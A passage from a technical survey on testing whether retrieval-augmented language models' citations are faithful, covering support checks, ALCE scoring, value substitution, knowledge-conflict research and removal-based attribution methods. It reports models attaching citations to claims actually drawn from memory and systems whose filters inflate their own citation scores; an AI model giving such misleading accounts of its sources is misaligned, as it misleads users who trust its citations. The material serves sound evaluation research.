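The reader, the recaller and the matcher in the bridge example all passed the support check. It is still the right check to run first, because it needs only the response and the retrieved passages, and a citation that fails it cannot be faithful. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that write from evidence, found that most evaluations of attribution use this kind of check, testing whether the source implies the text.

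### How to run the check

The evaluator first confirms that the cited passage was in the model's context. This requires a log of what the model received, because a link to a web page doesn't show which part of the page the system retrieved.

The next step is to turn the marked words into a claim that makes sense by itself. A reader can't check "It establishes the concept of inertia" without knowing what "it" refers to. The claim is even harder to identify when the marker is on a single word. When Wallat and colleagues asked a model how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, it answered that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months, and it attached two citations to the word "novel". The claim could be that *The Choice* is a novel or that the coma happens in the novel, and a passage might support only one of these. Many sentences also contain several facts. *ALiiCE*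 (2024), a method for grading citations placed inside sentences, splits each sentence into "atomic claims" and checks them separately.

The evaluator then decides whether the passage implies the claim. The evaluator can be a person, a general language model, or an entailment model, which is a classifier trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one implies the other.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Each judge read one sentence and one cited passage and chose full, partial or no support. The prompt for GPT-4o suggested asking whether one could accurately write "according to the citation" before the statement. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of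 pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

On other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have caused some of that rise, so an independent check requires hiding it. The human labels were also imperfect. Another person re-judged 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors, although agreement beyond chance was low with both (Cohen's kappa of 0.27 and 0.07, respectively).

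*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that a newer judge, GPT-5 Mini, reached a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814 against the assessors' labels on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs. That is good enough to compare systems, but nearly one in five of its positive labels did not match the assessors'.

### Citation precision and recall

Most scores for whole answers derive from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE treats each sentence sᵢ as one statement, and Cᵢ is the set of passages that the sentence cites. An entailment model φ with 11 billion parameters takes a passage and a sentence and returns 1 if the passage implies the sentence and 0 if it doesn't.

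*Citation recall* measures whether the cited passages fully support each sentence. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and

φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1

and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* looks for citations that add nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

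φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

Suppose a system gives this three-sentence answer about the bridge:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1 (gives the date) and 2 (describes the traffic) | 1 | 1 for passage 1, 0 for passage 2 |
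| It cost $4 million and took three years to build. | 3 (gives the cost) and 4 (gives the building time) | 1 | 1 for passage 3, 1 for passage 4 |
| Work therefore began in about 1928. | None | 0 | No citations to score |

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67, and precision is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.75. Passage 3 alone cannot support its sentence, but it counts as relevant because the sentence would be unsupported without it.

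Gao and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the precision rule. If passage 3 had given both the cost and the building time, passage 4 would count as irrelevant, although it is a good second source for the building time. *ALiiCE* describes a case like this, and splitting the sentence fixes it, because passage 4 fully supports the claim about building time. The flaw matters in practice. ALCE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments, but they judged only 66.1% of the citations it flagged as irrelevant to be so.

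### How scoring choices change the result

Thakur and colleagues' method scores the bridge answer differently, giving 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial support. To save money, they judged only the first passage cited in each sentence. Passage 1 earns 1 point, and passage 3 earns 0.5 because it covers the cost but not the building time. Dividing the total by the two judged citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing it by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. The lower recall comes entirely from ignoring passage 4.

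The last sentence of the answer follows from the two before it, so there is no passage to cite, yet ALCE counts the missing citation as a failure. Xu and colleagues mark such statements "not applicable" in CiteEval and leave them out of the average, which would raise the answer's recall to 1. In their annotated answers, 9.3% of statements drew on earlier parts of the response and 0.6% restated the user's question. They also criticize the scoring method published with LongCite, a set of models trained to cite, for the opposite error of giving full marks to every statement that needed no citation, which inflates the scores of long answers.

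Another choice is whether to count statements that should have a citation but lack one. LongCite-9B scored 0.564 when Xu and colleagues counted them and 0.843 when they graded only the statements with citations. The choice also reversed the order of the two best models. Llama-3-70b beat GPT-4o by 0.909 to 0.898 when missing citations counted, and lost by 0.926 to 0.949 when they didn't.

CiteEval's exclusions suit its purpose, but they are risky for testing faithfulness. Xu and colleagues also mark a statement "not applicable" if its content appears in none of the passages and must have come from the model's memory. If the model attached a citation to that statement anyway, the score would leave out the citation, although it is plainly unfaithful. A faithfulness test should exclude uncited reasoning and restatements, and keep every statement that has a citation.

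The answer about Gabby has five citations, two on "novel" and three on the book's title, which the model could have copied from the question. All five could pass a support check and give the answer perfect precision, even though "three months", the only thing the user asked about, has no citation. ALCE would test the whole sentence against the cited passages, so it would catch an error in the length of the coma. But if one of those passages happened to mention the three months, ALCE would count that detail as cited even though the model gave no citation for it.

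Scores also become less informative once developers optimize for them. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample that people also graded, this raised ChatGPT's automatic recall on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, by 8.6 points, but its human-judged recall by only 4.6. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

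Some systems now run the support check as part of writing the answer. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an entailment model to discard unsupported statements and attach citations to the rest, then grades the result with citation precision and recall. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that filtering citations raised a system's automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99, but warns that using the filter with this grading procedure was circular. In a related task with human grading, the methods' precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly, but a score of 0.99 deserves little weight when the system filters with the same kind of check used to grade it.

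### Why support says little about origin

A support check compares a statement with the cited passage, so a claim written from memory passes whenever that passage happens to contain the same fact. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions without any passages, then cited the best match for each sentence from 100 retrieved passages. None of these citations could be faithful, yet citation recall was 26.7%. It was 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages and wrote its own citations. Gao and colleagues found that the answers from memory were often correct but worded unlike any retrieved passage, which made them hard to match with a source. The gap may therefore not show that support checks can distinguish the two kinds of answer.

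Matching after the fact can do much better than that. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) found that adding or checking citations after drafting gave high coverage with competitive correctness. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared two models prompted to cite as they wrote with a system that wrote its answer first, then searched for sources without using any information about how the model had produced it. On ASQA, the search after writing scored 93.7 out of 100 for how well the cited documents matched the ones annotators had listed, while the prompted models scored 33.9 and 18.2. The task was easy, with fewer than two documents per question on average, and one of the prompted models did better than the search on a set of biomedical questions.

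A model that writes its own citations can do the same matching, which is why post-rationalized citations usually pass the support check.

### Entailment models and claims of known origin

Abbas and colleagues tested whether support scores could reveal if a claim came from the model's memory or from the context. They had labeled each claim's origin by putting a false value into the passages in the context and seeing which value the model reported. They then used an entailment model to score how strongly the passages supported each claim, taking the score from the most supportive passage. If support reveals origin, claims from memory should score lower.

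They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim from memory has a lower support score than a randomly chosen claim from the context. For example, if two claims from memory score 0.2 and 0.6 and two from the context score 0.5 and 0.9, the claim from memory scores lower in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

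Abbas and colleagues ran four entailment models on the claims of six language models:

| Language model | DeBERTa-v3-base | DeBERTa-v3-large | RoBERTa-base | DeBERTa with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.553 | 0.650 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.452 | 0.415 | 0.538 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.505 | 0.476 | 0.547 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.526 | 0.537 | 0.573 | 0.519 |
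| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.506 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.487 | 0.543 | 0.540 |

The scores range from 0.415 to 0.650, with a mean of 0.532. The highest is based on only six claims from memory and has an approximate interval of 0.41 to 0.89. Excluding results from the smallest language model, no score is above 0.579. Checking only the cited passage did not help. On 408 claims from Qwen2.5-7B, it gave an AUROC of 0.532 (interval 0.415 to 0.646).

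Abbas and colleagues call the cause structural. They say a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so the passage entails the claim and no verifier could flag the citation.

That argument holds for ordinary retrieval but not for their experiment, which replaced the true value in every passage, so that a claim from memory contradicted whatever it cited. The cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the 373 claims from the context. Searching the cited passage for the value would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.98, although this would not make a useful detector, because the labels come from the same edits. The entailment model failed to detect this real difference in support between the two groups.

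On average, the entailment model even ranked the two groups in the wrong order, with a mean entailment of 0.329 for claims from memory and 0.214 for claims from the context. The low score for the context claims is odd, since nearly all of their cited passages contained the value. The sentences may have included other details that the passages lacked. The model may also give higher scores to statements that are true in the world, having learned some facts in training, but Abbas and colleagues did not test this.

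One of their examples suggests that long sentences were part of the problem. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977, while the edited passages said 1952. The passages can support most of that sentence even though the date doesn't match. If the evaluator splits the sentence, "*Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977" becomes a separate claim that the passages contradict. The test also left out stronger verifiers. ALCE's entailment model is much larger, and its training data included VitaminC, a collection of nearly identical passages that differ in whether they support a claim. A current language model acting as judge might do better still.

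The experiment is therefore good evidence that small entailment models miss changed values, but weak evidence that verifiers can't, in principle, detect a claim's origin. That limit holds regardless of the experiment, because a perfect verifier would pass any claim that an unedited passage states, whatever its origin. A more direct test would score the model's original answers against the original passages and use the edited run only to learn each claim's origin. The result for an accurate verifier should then be near 0.5.

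A good support check can catch a claim made from memory when it conflicts with the passages, as can happen in practice when the model remembers an outdated figure. This works only if the verifier detects wrong numbers, so an evaluator should test that before relying on the check. *NumPert* (2025) tests language models on claims whose numbers conflict with the evidence, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is 351 meters tall when the source gives 330. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) applies five kinds of alteration, including ranges, approximations and random numbers, to thousands of claims. An evaluator can easily build a smaller test from a system's own answers by changing one number in each claim that the passages support and counting how many of the altered claims the verifier still accepts.

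## Changing the facts in the cited passage

An evaluator can test whether a passage influenced a claim, rather than only supporting it, by changing a fact in the passage and running the model again. In the bridge example, if the evaluator changes the date in passage 1 from 1931 to 1948, a model that takes the date from that passage should answer "1948".

### What an unchanged answer means

Wallat and colleagues' altered-passage condition allows a model to keep its answer after the edit if it reaches that answer in a different way. This exception is reasonable, since a careful reader who finds an odd date in one source will also check other sources. But it means that an unchanged answer proves very little about whether the citation is faithful.

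Suppose the model still answers "1931" after the date in passage 1 is changed to 1948. It may have answered from memory both times, in which case the original citation was unfaithful. Or it may have taken the date from passage 1 the first time, then either taken it from passage 3 after the edit or answered from memory because 1948 was implausible. In both of these cases, the original citation was faithful and the condition holds.

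Some of this becomes visible if the model also reports which passages it used. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, asked Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 for an answer, a confidence level and a list of the passages used. They then removed one passage, or replaced it with another on the same topic that did not support the answer, and scored the change in behavior:

D = 0.5 · J + 0.3 · (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 · (change in confidence)

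J is the share of the passages listed in either run that appear in only one list. If the model lists passages 1 and 2 in the first run and only passage 2 in the second, J is 0.5, and D is 0.25 even if the answer and the confidence stay the same. D averaged 0.61 to 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B on questions that required combining several passages. Jain and Vedam report that behavior often changed substantially while measures of the answer did not.

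A model's list of the passages it used could help an evaluator notice that it has switched to another passage. But the list, like a citation, is the model's own account of what it did, so it is not independent evidence that the citations are faithful.

A harder problem is that editing the passage may change how the model answers, so the edited run may not show what the model did in the original run. The passage and the model's memory usually agree in the original run, but they conflict in the edited one. A model might use the passage when its date looks right and fall back on memory when it doesn't, so the test would count a faithful citation as unfaithful. Another model might answer from memory when the passage agrees with it but follow the passage when they conflict. The test would then credit the passage with a claim that originally came from memory.

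If the answer stays the same after the cited passage is edited, that is evidence against the original citation only if the model chose its source in the same way both times, which we can't confirm from the outputs. This is more likely when the edit is small and believable, because the model is then less likely to treat the edited passage differently.

### How value substitution works

Abbas and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that software can run on hundreds of claims:

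1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The software looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips the case if the number is also in the question, because the model could read it there.
3. It replaces the number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
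5. If the new answer gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the context. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory. An answer with neither number gets no verdict. An answer with both usually gets none either, although Abbas and colleagues later made an exception for some of these.

In one case, the question was when Apple made the first iPhone, and the edited passages gave the year as 1967. Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer is wrong, but its citations are faithful, because the model could only have gotten the year from the passages.

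In another case, the question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. Passages 1 and 2 had been edited to read 1866, but the model answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited both passages. Since 1037 was no longer in the context, it must have come from the model's training.

The Seljuk case also shows how much the choice of false value matters. Most edits moved a year by 18 to 40 years. But the software treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplied other numbers, which is presumably how 1037 became 1866. A model that had read the original passage carefully could still have rejected a date 829 years too late. The case is therefore good evidence that the model used memory in the edited run, but weak evidence that it did so in the original run.

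### How often claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran the procedure on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 800 ASQA questions, with two worked examples of the citation format in the prompt. For each model, between 542 and 613 answers contained a number the software could edit.

| Model | Claims with a verdict | From memory | Rate (95% interval) | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
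|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, but most of the evidence comes from the smallest and largest models, because the intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models all overlap. The difference between families is at least as large. Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, and their intervals don't overlap.

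Larger models probably show higher rates because they remember more. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of its claims. In the edited run, 13.2% of those claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims whose number it could not produce. But the model followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 claims. A model's ability to answer without passages is therefore a poor guide to whether it used them.

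The last two columns of the table are the most worrying for anyone who relies on citations. In the four largest models, claims from memory had citations about as often as claims from the context did. The edit had removed the claimed number from every passage, so the memory claims should have had no citations. The same four models cited fairly accurately when they used the context. When a context claim had a citation, at least one cited passage contained the number in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model.

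The 0.5B model's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because the model rarely cited anything. Only one of its six memory claims had a citation.

### What distorts the rate

**Leftover values.** At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then have the year 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read the year in the title, but the procedure would still count the answer as memory. Human annotators exposed the error when they disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of titles.

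Editing the titles as well, and discarding cases where the question still contained the original number, lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many answers, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Many RAG systems put a title in front of each passage, so it is easy to leave the old value there by mistake. An evaluator should search the whole prompt, including file names and web addresses, for the old value in any form, such as a date written out in words.

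The further the false year was from the true one, the more often the models kept the true year. The table also shows how many times Qwen2.5-14B objected to the edited passages.

| Distance of the false year | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

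The original answers were the same in all three rows, so their true origins cannot explain the differences between rows. Abbas and colleagues concede that the procedure partly measures how implausible the false value is, and that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the result better than origin does. They consider the smallest edits the closest to a measure of origin. That seems right, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates than the headline figures. Even these estimates could be too low, because a model that normally answers from memory may accept a small correction from a passage.

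Qwen2.5-14B reported the edited value but questioned it in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller Qwen models never. For example, when the edited passages said that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that date, cited two passages and added that the dates looked unusually high and could be an error. In other answers of this kind, it also stated the value it had learned in training and objected to the source.

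Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from the context, because the answer asserts the false value. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Counting them as memory would raise it to 47%, but that would be a mistake, because the cited date came from the passages. The sudden increase at 14 billion parameters is a concern for tests of larger models, because a model that recognizes an altered passage may treat it differently from an ordinary one. Small edits reduce the problem but still drew 43 objections.

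Between 19% and 24% of the cases received no verdict. For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of 545 cases had none. The model's true rate of answering from memory could therefore range from about 10%, if none of those answers came from memory, to 33%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the published interval of 10.4% to 16.9% does not reflect this uncertainty.

After correcting the title error, Abbas and colleagues had three annotators judge 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels. When a majority of annotators agreed on a judgment, it matched the automatic label in 82.8% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.658), which was closer agreement than the annotators had with one another. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the software labeled the answer "context" and the annotators labeled it "memory". Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it. The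 annotators saw only the edited run, so their agreement with the labels helps confirm that the software classified those answers correctly, but it does not show that the models relied on the same sources in the original run.

The software could edit only numbers. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a suitable number, compared with only 21.8% of the QAMPARI answers and 16.5% of the answers to ELI5's "how" and "why" questions. Qwen2.5-7B's rates of 4.5% on ELI5 and 2.4% on QAMPARI are based on four and three claims from memory, respectively. Nobody knows whether explanations, names and causal claims would give similar rates. The software also mishandled some of the numbers it found, such as by matching "1982" inside "1982–83", but excluding the affected cases barely changed the result.

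Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages had no significant effect, and rates stayed between 7.7% and 9.3% for one to ten passages. A comparison of two systems therefore needs the same examples in both prompts. A test of a single system should use the prompt it uses in practice.

### Earlier research on conflicts between memory and context

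Researchers developed this kind of edit to study answers, before the current interest in citations. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) examined when a model ignores the passage it is given. In the paper's opening example, a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

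They looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit, and pₛ is how often it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, M is 20/70, or 29%. M ignores answers that match neither value, as does the rate that Abbas and colleagues report, which has the same form. Longpre and colleagues found many such answers. Some were other names from the passage, and some appeared nowhere in it.

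Memorization also rose with model size in these experiments, from under 15% on familiar questions at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Researchers had trained these older models specifically on question-answering data, and much of what the models remembered came from that training. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, attributed the effect almost entirely to this training. The size of these early rates is a poor guide to current models, which usually answer without such training.

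As a control in the 2021 experiments, Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These edits made nothing in the passage false, but the model's answer matched neither name at least 15% of the time, partly because strict matching rejected some correct answers. An evaluator can make a few harmless edits of this kind to estimate how often any edit disturbs the answer, and should be suspicious of a value substitution result that is not clearly larger than that rate.

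Automatic edits can also produce nonsense. Chen, Zhang and Choi point out that the method once gave "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team the Detroit Lions played on Thanksgiving. Even a sensible value may conflict with the rest of the passage. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1931, three years after work began in 1928, changing only the opening date creates a contradiction that could keep a model from using the new date.

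Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that a large disagreement in the literature comes from how the false passages were made. By that account, the models that Longpre and colleagues tested on edited passages kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. When other researchers gave models fluent passages written to support the false answer, the models followed the passages about 96% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not test edited and rewritten passages side by side.

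Someone should read the edited passages before running the test. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 1,000 edits for fluency, support for the false answer and traces of the true one. They accepted 88.1% on every criterion, so roughly one edit in eight had a defect. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on average, models adopted a false answer most often when it came near the end of the evidence text and least often when it came in the middle. Editing a fact where it stands is therefore better than adding a new sentence.

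The choice of facts also affects the result. Jeripity Venkata found that models that had already given their own answer resisted a contradicting sentence more when the subject was well known. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata failed to reproduce this on a set of mostly stable facts about films and books. A test built from famous, settled facts could easily misrepresent how a system behaves when it answers questions about a company's current prices.

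### Editing one passage or all of them

Changing a fact in every passage that states it shows whether the model's claim came from the context or from memory. If the model still gives the original value, no passage in the edited context supplied it, so the citation is suspect whichever passage is cited. If the model gives the false value, the claim came from the context, but not necessarily from the cited passage. For example, the model could read a bridge's date in passage 3 and cite passage 1.

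To find out whether the cited passage mattered, the evaluator has to edit that passage alone. Suppose passages 1 and 3 both say 1931, and the model cites passage 1. The two tests can be combined as follows, using 1948 as the false date:

| Answer with every passage edited | Answer with only passage 1 edited | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1948 | Passage 1 determined the date |
| 1948 | 1931 | The context determined the date, but passage 1 was not decisive |
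| 1931 | 1931 | The date came from memory |
| 1931 | 1948 | The answers are inconsistent, and the evaluator should repeat the test |

The most useful result is an answer of 1948 when only passage 1 has been edited. The model followed the cited passage even though passage 3, and perhaps the model's memory, still contained the original date, 1931. This is strong evidence that passage 1 affected the date in the edited run, and good evidence that it did so in the original run.

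If the answer goes back to 1931 when only passage 1 is edited, the cause is unclear. The model may have used passage 3 all along, which would make the citation unfaithful. It may have used both passages, or it may have used passage 1 and turned to passage 3 only when the two disagreed. It may also have relied on its memory to resolve the disagreement. Chen, Zhang and Choi found that models favored the original answer when only some passages had been changed. Editing every passage creates what *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), following earlier work, calls a "context-memory" conflict, while editing one also creates an "inter-context" conflict between passages. The model may handle these conflicts differently.

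Giving each source its own date would remove much of this ambiguity. The evaluator could change the date in passage 1 to 1952 and every other mention of it to 1948, leaving 1931 as the date in the model's memory. An answer of 1952 then points to passage 1, 1948 to another passage, and 1931 to memory. Swapping the two false dates and repeating the test would show whether the model chose a date for its plausibility rather than its source. But the passages now contradict one another, so a capable model may report the disagreement instead of choosing a date. The model may also choose the date that appears in more passages, even if it relied on passage 1 when they all agreed.

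The citation in the edited run is also informative. If the model answers "1948" and now cites passage 3, it has found and cited other evidence, which the condition allows. If it answers "1948" and still cites passage 1, which says 1952, the citation is wrong, and a simple text search can detect the error. This is a worse failure than citing a contradicting passage when every passage is false, because a correct citation was available.

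Even this check would often miss the matcher from the earlier bridge example. The passage with the reported date will often also share the most words with the claim, so the matcher's citation will look right.

### Evidence from frontier models

No published study appears to have used value substitution to test the citations of a 2026 frontier model. Anyone who can supply their own documents to a commercial model could run the test, because it requires control over the passages and a copy of the answer. Abbas and colleagues say that closed models do not reveal the token probabilities their method requires, but only the detection scores they tested alongside value substitution need those probabilities.

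There are measurements of whether such models follow false evidence, though without citations. Jeripity Venkata gave models a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by a question about it. The table shows how often they gave the false answer:

| Model | False sentence and question only | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
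|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |

When told to use only the document, all three models gave the false answer every time. The prompt therefore had far more effect than the choice of model. These results also suggest running the edited version in a new conversation. If the earlier answer is still in the conversation, the model may repeat it, and the test would then overstate how much the model relies on memory.

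Zhou and colleagues obtained much lower figures with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used questions that each model could answer correctly without passages, then changed the answer in one passage. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20% of the time when told to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. That fell to about 8% when it was told to prefer its own knowledge over documents that conflicted with well-known facts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 16% and 6%.

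The 20% and 98% figures are hard to reconcile. Fame doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 followed the lone false sentence 98.7% of the time even for the best-known subjects. The other passages may explain part of it. Zhou and colleagues left them as they were, and some may have contained the true answer. In a separate check on 500 questions whose other passages contained neither answer, Llama-3-8B, told to trust the documents, adopted the false answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 35% to 45% in the main experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the check used a compressed version of the model and different questions. When no passage was edited, the same model almost never gave the false answer, which confirms that the edits were responsible.

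Neither set of figures can be converted into a rate of unfaithful citations, because Jeripity Venkata did not ask for citations and Zhou and colleagues prohibited them in their prompt. Also, a model that does not adopt a false answer may not have answered from memory, since it may have found the true answer in another passage or given a third answer. The effect of worked examples on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that asking for citations could change how much a model relies on its passages, so the test has to be run with citations turned on.

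## Removing passages to see what the answer depended on

Removing a passage works as well for a name or a long explanation as for a date, whereas value substitution needs a fact that software can swap for a false one, which in practice has mostly meant a number. Removal also puts nothing false into the prompt. Its weakness is that the model may still get the same claim from another passage or from memory.

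### Leave-one-out

In leave-one-out, the evaluator removes one passage, keeps everything else, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, score passage d as

a(d) = (1 / |y|) · [ log p(y | q, C) − log p(y | q, C without d) ]

Here y is the answer, |y| is its length in tokens, q is the question, C is the context, and p is the probability the model assigns. A positive score means the answer became less likely without the passage. If the answer is the single token "1931" and removing the passage lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.70, the score is log(0.98 / 0.70), or 0.34. If the same drop occurs at one token in a twelve-token sentence and the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the score is only 0.03, because it is averaged over all twelve tokens. An evaluator who cares about a date should therefore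 measure the change at the date.

For this test, the evaluator feeds the original answer back into the model and reads off the probabilities instead of generating a new answer, so testing k passages takes k + 1 passes through the model.

Without access to probabilities, the evaluator has to generate a new answer without the passage and compare it with the original. *RAGONITE*, a system described in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024), scores a passage by how similar these two answers are. This comparison can miss a passage's effect because, as Faizan and Alharthi point out in *ProvenAI* (2026), a word's probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the word remains the most likely choice, so the output stays the same. The comparison can also exaggerate an effect, because a rewording that keeps the meaning counts as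 a change.

Removal also shortens the prompt and moves the later passages forward. If the software renumbers them, the citation markers in the stored answer point to the wrong passages, which could make the answer less likely for reasons unrelated to evidence. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping each passage's label fixed. They also replaced a passage with neutral text of the same length and got similar results, so the change in position seems to matter little.

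### ContextCite

Leave-one-out becomes expensive when the evaluator wants a score for every sentence in a long context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the scores from a smaller number of random removals:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list v of d ones and zeros, and delete every source marked 0. Each source has an even chance of staying, so about half the context is missing each time.
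3. Compute f(v), the probability of the original answer given what remains.
4. Convert it to a logit, log(f / (1 − f)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but logits have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
5. Repeat this n times and fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the logits. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero.
6. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

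The method relies on most sources having little effect on any one statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and 32 random removals were enough to find them. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, as the formula assumes.

To test a citation, an evaluator can treat whole passages as sources and check whether the cited passage gets a high weight. The same method can score a single statement by using the probability of that statement given the answer so far.

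Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of the statement fell, and by checking how well the scores predicted the effects of other random removals. On three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity. Since both tests measure the effects of removing sources, the results are good evidence that ContextCite predicts those effects.

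### Necessity and sufficiency

A statement often cites several pieces of text. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test them as a group, once by removing all of them and once by removing everything else. For a statement r and a set E of cited sentences, the two scores are:

Necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

When the scores are added, log p(r | C) cancels out, leaving log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

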